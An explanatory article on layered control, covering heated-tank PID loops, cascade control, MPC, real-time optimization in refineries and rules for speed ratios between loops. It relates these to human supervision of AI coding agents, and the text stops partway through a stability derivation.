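# Slow supervision of fast automated control: layered control from process plants to AI agents

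## Loops, setpoints and layers: the basic ideas

In layered control, a slow upper layer sets targets and limits for an automated system, and a faster lower layer acts to meet them. The upper layer may be a person, a computer program or another controller. Oil refineries, aircraft, walking robots and planetary rovers work this way. So do AI agents, which are programs that use tools such as a command line or a web browser to carry out tasks for a person. In all of these systems the lower layer acts many times between the upper layer's checks, which raises the question of when such infrequent checks are enough to keep the lower layer under control.

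The question is practical for AI because many laws and company guidelines rely on a "human in the loop", a person who supervises what the system does. In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) object that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, and that hardly anyone asks whether a given system allows for proper oversight. Engineers have dealt with slow supervision of fast machinery for about a century, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from them.

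### One loop

A simple example is a tank of water heated by a steam coil. Cold water flows in, warm water flows out, and a valve on the steam pipe determines how much heat the tank gets. To keep the water at 60 °C, someone could stand at the valve and adjust it by hand, which is how early chemical plants ran. Skogestad (2023) recalls in a review, *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, that plants once had one operator for each valve, and that this soon became impractical.

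A feedback loop takes over the operator's job. A thermometer measures the water temperature, and a controller compares the reading with the target, called the setpoint, and adjusts the steam to shrink the difference. A disturbance is anything outside the controller's command that pushes the temperature away from the setpoint, such as a colder feed or a drop in steam pressure. Disturbances are the main reason for having control, because without them someone could find the right valve position once and leave it there. Skogestad defines control as actively using the inputs to counteract disturbances so that the outputs stay near their setpoints.

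In an alternative called feedforward, the controller measures the disturbance itself, such as a drop in the temperature of the incoming water, and changes the steam before the tank has cooled. This can be quicker than feedback, but it depends on a good model of how much steam a given drop requires. Feedback tolerates a poor model much better, because the thermometer shows any remaining error and the controller makes a further correction.

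The simplest continuous controller makes the steam flow proportional to the error e, the setpoint minus the measured temperature: steam = bias + K·e, where K is a fixed gain and the bias is the flow that normally suffices. This has a flaw. If the feed turns colder for good, the tank needs more steam for good, and the formula supplies extra steam only while an error persists. The tank therefore settles somewhat below 60 °C. In the 1920s operators fixed this by changing the bias by hand, so that a person acted as a slow loop around a fast automatic one. Instrument makers then automated the correction by adding a term that accumulates the error over time:

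steam = bias + K·e + (K/τ_I)·∫e dt

The constant τ_I determines how quickly the accumulated error affects the steam. The last term, called integral action, keeps changing the steam until the error is zero.

The controller can do so only within limits. Some limits are physical. If the water is still too cold when the steam valve is fully open, the controller cannot add more heat, however large the error grows. People impose other limits on the result, for instance that the water must never boil. Unlike a setpoint, which is a value to stay close to, a limit is a value not to cross.

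Engineers usually describe the speed of such a loop by its closed-loop time constant, τ_c, which is the time the temperature takes to cover about 63% of the way to a new setpoint. "Closed-loop" means that the controller is switched on, so the time constant describes the tank and controller together. Many loops roughly follow a curve on which the fraction of the change completed after time t is 1 − e^(−t/τ_c), where e ≈ 2.718, and this fraction is about 63% when t = τ_c. If the tank's temperature loop has a time constant of five minutes and someone raises the setpoint from 60 to 70 °C, the water reaches about 66.3 °C after five minutes, 68.6 °C after ten, 69.5 °C after fifteen and 69.8 °C after twenty. Any pure delay before the temperature starts to change adds to these times.

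### A loop inside a loop

The temperature controller often does not move the valve itself. It sends a target steam flow to a second controller, which measures the flow and moves the valve until the flow matches the target. This arrangement is called cascade control, and in it the output of the outer loop is the setpoint of the inner loop. The tank now has three layers. A person chooses 60 °C, perhaps once a shift. The temperature controller uses the gap between 60 °C and the thermometer reading to set the target steam flow, and the flow controller sets the valve position to reach that target.

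The second loop helps, for example, when the steam pressure drops. With a single loop, the valve stays where it is, less steam gets through, and the water begins to cool. The controller responds only when the thermometer registers the cooling, perhaps minutes later. With two loops, the flow meter registers the drop in flow at once and the flow controller opens the valve further within seconds, so the water hardly cools.

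The inner loop also compensates for the valve's uneven response. The same quarter turn may change the steam flow a lot at one opening and only a little at another. If L is the total amplification around the inner loop, through controller, valve and flow meter, the loop delivers a fraction L/(1 + L) of the flow that the outer loop requests. With L = 100, that is 99.0%. If the valve becomes half as responsive, L falls to 50 and the fraction to 98.0%, which would barely affect the temperature controller. Skogestad calls this effect "seemingly incredible", and it is a large part of why layering works, because it lets the upper layer command a steam flow without a model of the valve.

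The valve's unevenness still changes how fast the loop responds. In one of Skogestad's worked examples, a process that responds 50% more strongly than expected shortens the closed-loop time constant from 4 seconds to 2.67, and a weaker response would lengthen it. Engineers have rules of thumb for the speed ratio between the loops, and the ratio has to allow for such changes.

Adding the inner loop also leaves the upper layer with the same number of things to adjust. The temperature controller now adjusts the flow setpoint instead of the valve position. Skogestad's lecture slides *Supervisory control* state the general rule that setpoints replace the physical inputs one for one. However, the outer loop must now run more slowly than the inner one.

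### Why one controller rarely does everything

The *Supervisory control* slides advise against using one program to take in every measurement in a plant, work out the most profitable way to run it, and move every valve, though they concede that this would be optimal in theory. Such a controller needs a detailed model of how everything in the plant changes over time. It is hard to tune, costly to maintain and fragile when the model is wrong, and it is difficult to speed up only the parts that need speed. Skogestad's *Control structure design for complete chemical plants* (2004) notes that a chemical plant may have thousands of measurements and control loops. The paper's main objection to a single controller is the cost of building and tuning such a large model, which more computing power would not remove.

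The two jobs also need different kinds of knowledge. Whether 60 °C is the right temperature depends on the price of steam, what the next unit requires, and perhaps next week's orders, all of which change over hours or days. Choosing the temperature takes a lot of data and usually a steady-state model of the whole plant, which doesn't describe how the plant moves from one state to another. Holding the water at 60 °C takes very little knowledge, roughly how strongly and how soon the water responds to steam, but the controller must use it every second or so. The two models need not agree in detail. If the lower layer has integral action and the plant can reach the setpoint, the temperature ends up there despite errors in the lower layer's model.

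Aerospace engineers made the same split for other reasons. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024) describes how, on the Apollo missions, guidance computed a path to the destination and a separate control function fired the actuators to follow it. An unstable vehicle needs frequent corrections, so the control function has time to compute only simple formulas. Guidance plans far ahead, which takes longer to compute, so it issues commands less often.

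The AI textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* explains in its section *Hierarchical Control* that a single reasoning engine between a robot's sensors and its motors is too slow for tasks such as avoiding obstacles. Its example of a layered design is a delivery robot. The top layer has a list of named places to visit and passes down the coordinates of the next one, with a time limit of 200 steps. The middle layer, which contains no place names, steers towards those coordinates and turns left whenever a whisker sensor touches something. It reports back only whether the robot has arrived, and the top layer contains nothing about whiskers.

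This is good evidence that layering works, though most of it comes from practice. Matni and colleagues say robot builders know from experience that layered control is the best way to run a robot, and arguably the only way, but that there is very little analysis of why. Skogestad advocates simple, separate controllers against colleagues who prefer large optimizing ones, but he also names cases where the split works badly. A batch process, which makes one load at a time, is never at rest, so an upper layer that assumes a plant at rest may be of little use. A slow optimizer can also fall behind when disturbances are frequent, so that the plant does not run at its optimum, according to his conference abstract *Real-Time Optimization with Changing Active Constraints Solved through Decentralized Feedback Control* (2023). His remedy is to give part of the optimizing to the fast layer, by choosing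 quantities that keep the plant near its optimum when the fast loops hold them constant.

### How often the layers act

The periods below range from a thousandth of a second to weeks, a factor of more than half a billion. The last row comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), in which the AI company Anthropic analysed how people use its programming agent, Claude Code.

| Layer | Typical period | Source |
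|---|---|---|
| Robot motor loop | 1 millisecond or less | Matni and colleagues |
| Robot path planner | Longer than the motor loop's; depends on computing time | Matni and colleagues |
| Valve loop in a plant | Often recalculates every second; a flow loop might have a time constant of 10 seconds | Skogestad (2023) |
| Supervisory control of a plant unit | Minutes | Skogestad (2004) |
| Local plant optimizer | About an hour | Skogestad (2004) |
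| Site-wide optimization; scheduling | Days; weeks | Skogestad (2004) |
| Person directing a coding agent | The agent works for a median of 45 seconds before it stops; for the longest 0.1% of turns, over 45 minutes in early January 2026 | Anthropic |

Mars rovers are near the slow end, receiving roughly one set of commands per sol, a Martian day of about 24 hours and 40 minutes.

The human row measures how long the agent runs before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. It does not include the time the person then takes to read and decide. A short run can still involve many actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, found that each human prompt set off around ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred.

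In that study, Anthropic also used a classifier to make a rough estimate of who made the decisions in each session. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). This is much like the tank, where a person chooses the temperature and a controller works out the steam. But a flow controller never chooses its own setpoint, whereas the coding agent, by this estimate, made almost a third of the planning decisions. Results from control theory apply to agents only to the extent that the upper layer sets the targets.

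### Three meanings of "slow"

A supervisor or controller can be slow in different ways, which need different remedies. Someone who visits the tank once a day, reads an accurate thermometer and resets the target on the spot updates rarely. A controller that recalculates every second but takes half an hour to warm a very large tank responds sluggishly. If the only measurement is a laboratory sample that comes back after two hours, even a quick and attentive controller acts on old information. More frequent visits would help in the first case but wouldn't make the laboratory results arrive sooner.

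In control theory these are the sampling time, the closed-loop time constant and the delay, and they are connected. Acting quickly on old information is dangerous because the controller keeps correcting an error that its earlier corrections have already fixed. The loop with the time constant of 2.67 seconds is stable only while the delay is below 4.19 seconds. With a longer delay, each correction arrives so late that it adds to the next swing. Skogestad therefore recommends a closed-loop time constant at least as long as the delay. When the two are equal, the process could respond about three times as strongly as expected before the loop became unstable.

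Checking a process infrequently has much the same effect as a delay. A controller that updates its output at intervals and holds it in between is using a decision that is, on average, half an interval old, so engineers add half the sampling time to the delay when they tune the loop. Someone who adjusts the tank once an hour is therefore in about the same position as someone who watches it constantly through a thermometer that lags by half an hour. By Skogestad's rule, they should not try to correct anything that plays out in much less than half an hour, so they have to leave a drop in steam pressure to the flow controller. The half-hour average is good enough for tuning a temperature loop, but for a limit that the water must never cross, engineers have to consider the worst case, in which a fault begins just after the person has looked and goes unseen for the full hour.

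## The control layers of a refinery or chemical plant

A refinery has hundreds or thousands of control loops like those of the heated tank, with further layers above them. *Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016), an introduction from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes four tiers. The bottom tier consists of the field devices, which are the sensors and valves. Above them, regulatory controllers each hold one quantity steady, such as a pressure or a flow. Advanced process control coordinates the quantities of a whole unit, such as a distillation column, and production control coordinates the units. In refineries, advanced process control is commonly model predictive control (MPC), which uses a model to plan ahead. Some plants add real-time optimization (RTO), which computes the most profitable setpoints.

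### Regulatory control

Most regulatory loops use PID control, which takes its name from its proportional, integral and derivative terms. AIChE gives an estimate of 5 billion such loops worldwide. The controller computes its output u, for example a valve opening, from the error e between setpoint and measurement:

u = bias + K·[e + (1/τ_I)·∫e dt + τ_D·de/dt]

The tank's temperature controller had the first two terms in the brackets. The third, the derivative term, responds to how fast the error changes. Suppose the tank is 3 °C too cold but warming by 0.5 °C a minute, K is 2% of valve opening per degree, and τ_D is two minutes. The proportional term opens the valve by 6% and the derivative term closes it by 2%, so the controller eases off before the water reaches its setpoint. Only some processes need this term. According to Skogestad, the first general-purpose controller with all three terms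 went on sale in 1939.

Some quantities keep drifting unless a control loop holds them steady. If 100 cubic metres of liquid an hour flow into a vessel and 99 flow out, nothing in the vessel corrects the difference, so the level rises until the vessel overflows. A level controller prevents this by opening the outlet valve slightly. The regulatory layer mainly exists to stop such drift within seconds or minutes. Engineers therefore choose to control quantities that respond strongly and quickly to a nearby valve, even if they have little to do with profit. The layer above can compensate for a poor choice of quantity by changing its setpoint.

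### Model predictive control

Separate loops can disturb each other. A distillation column separates a mixture by boiling it. Steam heats the bottom, and some of the condensed liquid, called reflux, flows back in at the top. Changing either the steam or the reflux changes the purity of both the top and bottom products. If one PID loop adjusts the steam and another adjusts the reflux, each loop's corrections disturb the other.

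MPC computes both adjustments together. It uses a model of how every output responds over time to every input, which engineers usually obtain by moving one input at a time and recording what happens. At each cycle the controller looks for the sequence of moves that minimizes

J = Σ_k [(y_k − y_s)ᵀ Q (y_k − y_s) + Δu_kᵀ R Δu_k]

The sum runs over the time steps from now to the end of the planning horizon. The predicted outputs are y_k, their setpoints are y_s, and the changes in the inputs, which are typically the setpoints of PID loops, are Δu_k. The weights in Q set the penalty for missing each setpoint, and those in R set the penalty for moving each input.

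A case with one input, one output and one time step shows what the weights do. Suppose the column is 4 °C below its setpoint, and each extra tonne of steam per hour raises the temperature by 2 °C. With a weight of 1 on the error and r on the change in steam flow, Δu, the controller minimizes (4 − 2Δu)² + r·Δu², and the best move is Δu = 8/(4 + r). If r = 0, the controller adds two tonnes an hour and closes the whole gap in one move. If r = 4, it adds one tonne an hour and closes half the gap, then half of the remainder in the next cycle. A larger r makes the controller slower but less likely to overreact when the model is wrong.

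The controller applies only the first move of its plan, then takes new measurements at the next cycle and plans again. Replanning provides the feedback, because each plan on its own relies entirely on the model. A wrong model could still leave a permanent error, so the early industrial versions added the latest difference between measurement and prediction to all later predictions. This correction serves the same purpose as integral action, although Skogestad notes that it works poorly for slow processes.

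The search is also subject to constraints. Matias and Acevedo (2025), in *Production scheduling based on Real-time Optimization*, simulated a plant that separates liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) from other products. Their MPC had to keep each product pure enough and each storage tank's level between a minimum and a maximum, and it could change an input only so much per step. The step limit was firm, but the controller could break the purity and level limits for a while, at a penalty in the cost function, so it still had a plan to follow when no plan satisfied every limit.

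The advantage of MPC over simpler arrangements depends on the plant. Skogestad recommends it where quantities interact strongly or where changes can be known in advance. He also cites Ricker's 1996 finding that separate PID loops handled the constraints better than a nonlinear MPC on the Tennessee Eastman problem, a simulated plant that researchers use to compare controllers. Outside refining and petrochemicals, most plants still rely on PID loops linked by simple logic.

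### Real-time optimization

An MPC will hold a column at its setpoints however unprofitable they are. RTO looks for profitable ones. In simple form, its objective is the plant's profit per second:

profit = p_P·P − p_F·F − p_Q·Q

P, F and Q are the flows of product, feed and energy, and each p is the matching price. The optimizer maximizes this subject to the equations that describe the plant and to safety and product-quality limits. The equations usually come from physics and chemistry, and they describe the plant only at steady state.

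Câmara, Quelhas and Pinto (2016), in *Performance Evaluation of Real Industrial RTO Systems*, examined two commercial RTO packages running on crude-oil distillation units in two Brazilian refineries. One cycle goes as follows:

1. **Detect steady state.** The software tests whether selected measurements have stopped drifting. One of the systems watched 10 flows and 18 temperatures and treated the unit as steady when a chosen percentage of them passed.
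2. **Reconcile the data.** The software averages about an hour of readings from each instrument. The averages never agree perfectly (the measured flows into a unit may not add up to the flows out), so it looks for values that satisfy the model's balances and stay close to the readings.
3. **Update the model.** It adjusts uncertain parameters, such as those that describe the crude oil. In these refineries one calculation covers reconciliation and updating. It minimizes Σ_j (z_j − ẑ_j)²/σ_j², where z_j is an averaged reading, ẑ_j the model's value for it and σ_j the spread of the readings, so that noisy instruments count for less.
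4. **Optimize.** With the updated model, the software searches for the most profitable setpoints within the limits. The model in one refinery had about 100,000 equations.
5. **Send the setpoints.** The advanced control layer receives them and works out how to move the unit there.

The software then waits for at least 30 minutes to two hours before it starts another cycle.

### From a price change to a valve

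Suppose a distillation column uses 10 tonnes of steam an hour. The ninth tonne recovers an extra 60 kg of product, worth $48, and the tenth recovers another 50 kg, worth $40. At $30 a tonne, both are worth buying. At 08:00 the price of steam rises to $45, so the tenth tonne now costs more than the product it recovers is worth. The times below are invented but realistic.

| Time | Layer | What happens |
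|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | People | Someone enters the new steam price |
| 08:05 | RTO | The column has been steady since before 07:00, so the software updates its model with the past hour's data and computes a slightly lower setpoint for product recovery |
| 08:06 to 08:45 | MPC | Recalculating every minute, it lowers the steam-flow setpoint from 10 to 9 tonnes an hour in small moves |
| About 40 seconds after each move | PID | The flow controller, with a time constant of 10 seconds, has completed 98% of the change by closing the valve a little |
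| 10:00 | Column | Temperatures and purities have settled |
| 11:00 | RTO | The software has a full hour of steady data and can run again |

Engineers usually want each layer to be four to ten times faster than the one above, so that it has time to finish before the upper layer acts again. The valve responds to the new price within minutes, but RTO's prediction can't be checked against the result for three hours. If the crude oil changes at 10:30, the column starts changing again and the wait restarts. The initial response to the price can also be late. If the feed had changed at 07:30, the software would have had no steady data at 08:00, and the column would have kept using the expensive steam.

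### The steady-state wait

Engineers call this delay the steady-state wait. A 2011 review of industrial practice by Darby and colleagues concluded that this wait fundamentally limits RTO, according to *Real-Time optimization as a feedback control problem* (Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad, 2022). A plant may seldom settle if disturbances are frequent or long-lasting. If one model covers several units, all of them must be steady at the same time.

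Steadiness is also hard to define. One common test computes the ratio R = s_d²/s², where s_d² measures how much successive readings differ and s² measures how much the readings vary overall. For pure noise around a constant value, R is about 2. If the signal drifts, successive readings are close together compared with the overall spread, and R falls. One of the Brazilian systems let its users set a minimum for s_d², which raises R and makes the test easier to pass. Câmara and colleagues applied both versions to eight signals over 23 days. The original test almost never classified the signals as steady, and the adjusted test almost always did. A test that is too strict leaves the optimizer idle, while one that is too lenient feeds data from a changing plant into a model that assumes a steady one. They saw the second problem in one of the flow signals.

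Câmara and colleagues also followed one system through 1,000 cycles in three months, about one every two hours. The reconciliation and update step found a solution in only 59.7% of them. Its estimates were unstable. Many of the parameters describing the crude commonly moved by as much as 20% between cycles an hour or two apart, though the refinery changed its crude only about once a week. In the cycles that succeeded, the median predicted gain from the new setpoints was just 0.01% of profit, and by the start of the next cycle, profit was typically below the forecast. All of these profit figures come from the model, so they don't show how much money the refinery made or lost, but they do suggest that many of the setpoint changes were responses to noise.

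Other obstacles help explain why plants use RTO less than its promoters expected. Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad list the cost of building a detailed model, the failure of large optimizations to converge, and conflicts with production planning. Many companies also lack engineers who can maintain RTO. Yet people keep trying because the potential gains are large. Cutler and Perry estimated in 1983 that RTO combined with advanced control could bring gains of up to 10% of profit.

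One way to avoid the wait is to update the steady-state model before the plant settles. This requires a dynamic model, which predicts how measurements change over time. At each step the software compares the prediction with the new reading and slightly corrects the estimated parameters. It then puts these parameters into the steady-state model and optimizes as usual.

Matias, Oliveira and colleagues (2021), in *Steady-state Real-time Optimization Using Transient Measurements on an Experimental Rig*, tested this hybrid method on a laboratory model of three undersea oil wells, with water in place of oil and air in place of the gas that operators inject to lift it. The optimizer divided a limited supply of air among the wells while the flow from two of them declined. The air-flow controllers took about 4 seconds to reach a new setpoint and the rig about 20 seconds to settle, so the team ran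 the optimizer every 10 seconds. Traditional RTO made its main changes only after the disturbances had stopped. It raised profit by about 1% on average compared with an equal split of the air, while the hybrid method raised it by about 1.8%. The paper's larger figures of 20% and 38% are these percentage gains added up over the minutes of the run. A fully dynamic optimizer, which also planned the path to the new steady state, did no better than the hybrid and took nearly twice as much computing time. Each experiment lasted 20 minutes, with two runs per method, on a rig that settles much faster than its disturbances develop.

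Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad favour using feedback for more of the optimizing. At an optimum inside the limits, the slope of profit with respect to each free setting is zero, so a loop can control the slope to a setpoint of zero. The loop doesn't need a steady plant or online optimization, and some versions don't need a detailed model. But plants rarely have an instrument that measures the slope, and estimating it may mean nudging the plant back and forth. Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026), in *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*, object that this is too slow in practice and that the slope is also zero at a minimum. They prefer to optimize with a model, and their study tests whether machine learning can supply one.

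### A good fit and a wrong optimum

Dake and colleagues simulated a plant that makes vinyl acetate, used in paints and glues, from ethylene, oxygen and acetic acid. The optimizer could change the three feed rates, the share of gas that the plant recycles, and the reactor temperature. Profit was the revenue from vinyl acetate minus the costs of feed, recycling and waste. Feeding too fast leaves too little time for the reaction, feeding too slowly makes too little product, and recycling more gas improves the yield but takes energy. The plant has a single best operating point, where profit is 7.4% of revenue.

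The team then treated parts of the plant as unknown and trained neural networks on its data. A "structured" model kept the known chemistry and mass balances and learned only the rates of the two reactions, while a "black-box" model learned the reactor's whole behaviour. The team trained each version 20 times from different random starting points. The data covered the full range in which the optimizer could search, so no model had to extrapolate. Most of the tests used data without noise.

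On data held back from training, the structured models trained on concentration measurements, the kind a real plant would have, were off by about 1.5 to 2.2% of the average concentration. The black-box models were off by about 4.8%. Within each type, all 20 versions made nearly the same predictions, which an engineer would normally take as a good sign. Yet when the team applied the recommended settings to the simulated plant, the worst structured model lost just over 30% of the achievable profit and the worst black-box model lost more than 50%. The models also had several "phantom" optima, peaks in predicted profit where the plant had none.

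The data did contain enough information to find the true optimum. A conventional model with the correct form of the reaction equations, using about 0.25% of the data with 1% measurement noise, lost only 1.28% of profit. Networks trained directly on the reaction rates, which a real plant can't measure, lost almost no profit. In one test, training started from one of these networks but used concentration data, and the training algorithm moved away from the good solution while the fit to the concentrations remained excellent.

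A model can fit this well and still lead to poor settings, because the optimizer relies on how profit changes with the settings, and small errors in the predicted concentrations can hide large errors in those slopes. Thin margins make this worse, since with profit at 7.4% of revenue, a 2% error in predicted sales equals more than a quarter of the profit. Searching for a maximum also favours settings where the model overestimates profit.

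The losses of 30% and 50% are the worst results from many runs on a simulated plant, measured against a perfect optimum. Dake and colleagues conclude that a plant with losses this large might do better without RTO, but this depends on how close to the optimum its operators already run it. The study also used each model only once, whereas a working RTO system would collect new data from the plant. Even then, refitting the same kind of model to the same kind of measurements might not correct the slopes.

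None of the lower layers would detect such a mistake. If RTO sets a reactor temperature 10 °C too high, MPC brings the reactor smoothly to that temperature and the PID loops remove the last fraction of a degree. The tracking error is then zero and, provided the plant stays within its limits, no alarm sounds. The lower layers follow whatever setpoints they receive, so the layers' models need not agree, but good control at the bottom will also carry out a bad decision from the top very precisely. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the profit the model predicted with actual sales and costs, because checking that the plant reached its setpoints won't reveal it.

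### One controller instead of layers

Economic MPC removes the setpoints passed between layers. A single controller minimizes J = J_$ + J_c over its planning horizon, where J_$ is the economic cost, or negative profit, and J_c is a penalty that keeps the control smooth and stable. It applies the first move and plans again, as ordinary MPC does. This can increase profit while the plant moves between states, a period that steady-state RTO does not account for. The advantage matters most for batch processes and for plants where prices or feeds change about as fast as the plant can respond.

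In a related criticism from robotics, Schroth, Morton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Timescale Model Predictive Control for Slow-Fast Systems* that an upper layer that leaves out the fast dynamics may choose inefficient or even unsafe plans. Splitting the problem into layers also makes it harder to balance goals that play out at different speeds. The usual obstacle to using a single controller instead is computing time, since it has to look far ahead in very small steps.

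The method relies on the fact that, under fairly mild conditions, errors in the distant part of a plan have little effect on its first move, which is the only one the controller applies. The controller uses a detailed model for the near future, then a simple one with only the slow dynamics. Each time step in the plan is also longer than the last by a constant factor. In simulations, this was 16 times as fast as a full-detail MPC for a wheeled robot, 3.3 times as fast for a drone carrying a load on a spring, and 5.4 times as fast for a flexible robotic arm. The control cost, a measure of how poorly the robot did its task, rose by only 0.05%, 0.29% and 0.091%.

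These results weaken the objection that a single controller takes too long to compute. They don't show that it beats a layered one, because Schroth and colleagues compared their method only with other single MPC controllers. The tasks were also robot movements with no economic objective, and there is still no proof that the method always remains stable.

Skogestad's first objection to the one-layer approach is the one he makes to any single plant-wide controller, the cost of its model. The engineer must also put a dollar value on robustness, the plant's ability to stay stable when the model is wrong, and there is no obvious way to choose one. Where the economics change slowly compared with the plant, optimizing and controlling separately loses little. He accepts that economic MPC may suit a few plants, but says that industry rarely uses it. Dake and colleagues also prefer steady-state RTO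 when disturbances are slow, because it takes less computation. The oil-well rig results fit this view, since planning the transitions brought no extra profit there.

Skogestad has the stronger argument for most continuous plants, because methods like the roboticists' do not make the model cheaper. Economic MPC would also be vulnerable to the error in the vinyl acetate study, since it searches a model for the most profitable settings.

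### Who approves the setpoints

In many plants, people choose the setpoints. Skogestad writes that decisions above the regulatory layer are often manual and that most plants have no optimization layer. In offshore oil production, operators and engineers decide every day how much gas to inject into each well.

Where RTO does run, people tend to give their approval in advance. In the cycle that Câmara and colleagues describe, the optimizer sends setpoints straight to advanced control without a person accepting each new set. People decide beforehand which settings the optimizer may change, which parameters it may adjust and what counts as steady operation. Câmara and colleagues found that engineers made these choices largely from experience and that the consequences were hard to foresee. For example, one tolerance in the steady-state test could determine whether the optimizer ran almost all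 the time or almost never.

Planners work above RTO, and their decisions can conflict with it. They decide on purchases, storage and production for weeks or months ahead, using the plant's average behaviour, while RTO uses its present state. Planning and RTO are both meant to maximize profit, but the best operating point for one unit today may not suit the month's plan. Matias and Acevedo add that schedulers often know little about the limits in the lower layers, so those layers either meet the targets at a higher cost or miss them.

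In Matias and Acevedo's simulation of an LPG plant, customers suddenly stopped taking one product and its tank began to fill. Operators would usually wait until the level reached a threshold and then cut the feed to the whole plant, which also reduces the output of every other product. The automatic scheme instead made the affected product purer, which slowed its flow into the tank. The tank reached its high mark about 400 minutes after demand stopped, and only then would the plant have to cut its feed. Matias and Acevedo compared the scheme with typical operator decisions but ran no trial with operators, so its economic advantage is plausible but has not been measured.

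Companies also switch off the upper layers. According to Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad, they often do so when a plant lacks the specialists to maintain an optimizer and its benefits fade. Operators can also lose trust in an optimizer if its setpoints are erratic. On the oil-well rig, a small change in the estimated parameters could move the best air flow for a well from its minimum to its maximum in a single cycle. Matias and colleagues therefore applied only 40% of each change the optimizer computed, giving up some profit so that plant staff would find the setpoints credible.

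Switching off RTO doesn't stop the plant. The MPC and PID loops keep holding the last setpoints they received, or new ones that an operator types in. The plant remains stable, but those setpoints gradually become less profitable.

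## How much faster the lower loop must be

Real-time optimization has to wait for a plant to settle, and the same problem arises on a smaller scale between any two layers. If the tank's temperature controller changes the steam setpoint before the flow controller has reached the previous one, it is reacting to a temperature that does not yet show the effect of its last change. It may then raise the setpoint when enough steam is already on the way.

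The speed ratio measures how much faster the lower layer responds than the upper layer. It is τ1/τ2, where τ1 is the closed-loop time constant of the upper layer and τ2 is that of the lower layer. For example, if a temperature loop with a time constant of 5 minutes supervises a steam-flow loop with a time constant of 10 seconds, the speed ratio is 30.

### Rules of thumb

Skogestad lists the ratios that process engineers recommend. In 1981, Shinskey recommended making the lower loop at least 4 times as fast as the upper one. Two later textbooks, by Skogestad and Postlethwaite and by Smith, recommend at least 5 times, and engineers often aim for 10 to allow for changes in the process. At a ratio of about 3 or less, according to a 1955 book by Young, the loops begin to resonate. They then respond at nearly the same rhythm, so corrections from one amplify the other's swings.

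Other engineers give similar numbers. The process-control engineer Greg McMillan calls a factor of 4 the "unofficial" rule in Control Global's *Cascade Control Perspective Tips*, but asks for more than 5 in *Five Rules*. *On the Dynamics of Control* (2025) gives the usual range as 3 to 10.

Designers of power converters, which turn one form of electric current into another, commonly make the inner loop 10 times as fast as the outer one. Mallik (2022) explains in *Robust Control Approaches for Minimizing the Bandwidth Ratio in Multi-Loop Control* that at this ratio the inner loop hardly shifts the timing of the outer one. For a first-order inner loop, the shift is roughly the angle whose tangent is 1 divided by the ratio, where 360° is one full cycle. The shift is 6° at a ratio of 10, 14° at 4 and 45° at 1.

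### Two derivations of the number four

The simpler argument for a factor of 4 assumes that the upper layer changes the lower layer's setpoint in steps, and that the lower layer should finish each step before the next. If the lower loop follows the usual exponential curve, it completes 1 − e^(−4), or 98.2%, of the change after four time constants, which is finished for practical purposes. A fifth time constant would add only about one percentage point.

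A temperature controller doesn't wait between steps, however. It adjusts the steam setpoint continuously, and Skogestad's second derivation covers this case. Suppose the controller asks for a rate of warming equal to the temperature error divided by τ1. If the flow loop delivered this at once, the temperature T would approach its setpoint T_s with time constant τ1. Because the flow loop delivers it with a lag of τ2, the temperature instead follows

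τ1τ2·d²T/dt² + τ1·dT/dt + T = T_s

If the remaining error changes in proportion to e^(st), the rate s must satisfy τ1τ2s² + τ1s + 1 = 0, so

s = [−τ1 ± √(τ1² − 4τ1τ2)] / (2τ1τ2)

When the expression under the root is zero or positive, both values of s are real and the error dies away without oscillating. This requires τ1² ≥ 4τ1τ2, or τ1/τ2 ≥ 4. If the ratio is below 4, the values are complex, so the temperature overshoots and swings back.

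The table applies this formula to the tank when someone raises the setpoint from 60 to 70 °C. The upper time constant is 5 minutes in every row. The slower flow loops might have a sticking or badly tuned valve.

| Speed ratio | Lower time constant | After 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | Highest temperature | Stays within 0.2 °C of 70 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 seconds | 66.3 °C | 68.8 °C | 70 °C | 18 minutes |
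| 4 | 75 seconds | 65.9 °C | 69.1 °C | 70 °C | 15 minutes |
| 1 | 5 minutes | 63.4 °C | 68.5 °C | 71.6 °C | 40 minutes |

The tank settles slightly sooner at a ratio of 4 than at 10, and at a ratio of 3 it would overshoot by only 0.04 °C. The resonance that Young described at 3 therefore probably comes from delays and lags that this simple model leaves out.

The argument for a ratio of 10 is that the process can change. If the steam valve becomes half as responsive, the flow loop slows down and τ2 doubles. If there is also less water in the tank, so that the temperature responds twice as strongly to steam, τ1 halves. Together these changes divide the ratio by four. If it started at 4, it falls to 1, and a loop that had no overshoot now overshoots by 16%. If it started at 10, it falls to 2.5, and the overshoot stays below 2%.

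A large ratio between neighbouring loops makes the top loop very slow when there are many layers. In Skogestad's example, four nested loops with a ratio of 10 between neighbours make the top loop 1,000 times slower than the bottom one. If the bottom loop is a flow controller with a time constant of 10 seconds, the top loop's time constant is almost three hours. With ratios of 4, it would be about 11 minutes.

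Limits that the upper layer enforces also take effect slowly. *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures* (Dirza, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2024) examines units that share a limited resource, such as oil wells drawing on one gas supply. A coordinator raises the price of the resource when the units use too much, and each unit's own controller responds to the price. The coordinator has to be at least five times slower than these controllers, so the units can exceed the limit until the price has risen enough. For limits that must hold at all times, the paper proposes having one of the fast controllers enforce them.

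### When the loops become unstable

The two-lag model can oscillate but never become unstable. When the roots are complex, their real part is −1/(2τ2), which is negative whatever τ1 is, so the swings always shrink. Even an upper loop a hundred times faster than the lower one would settle eventually. Real loops can become unstable because they contain further lags.

A thermometer in a thick protective sleeve, for instance, follows the water temperature with a lag of its own, τ3. Including it gives

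τ1τ2τ3s³ + τ1(τ2 + τ3)s² + τ1s + 1 = 0

At the edge of instability, the temperature swings forever without growing or shrinking. This corresponds to s = iω, where i² = −1 and ω is the frequency of the swing. The imaginary terms then cancel only if ω² = 1/(τ2τ3), and the real terms only if τ1(τ2 + τ3)ω² = 1. Combining the two gives the limiting value of τ1. The loop is stable if

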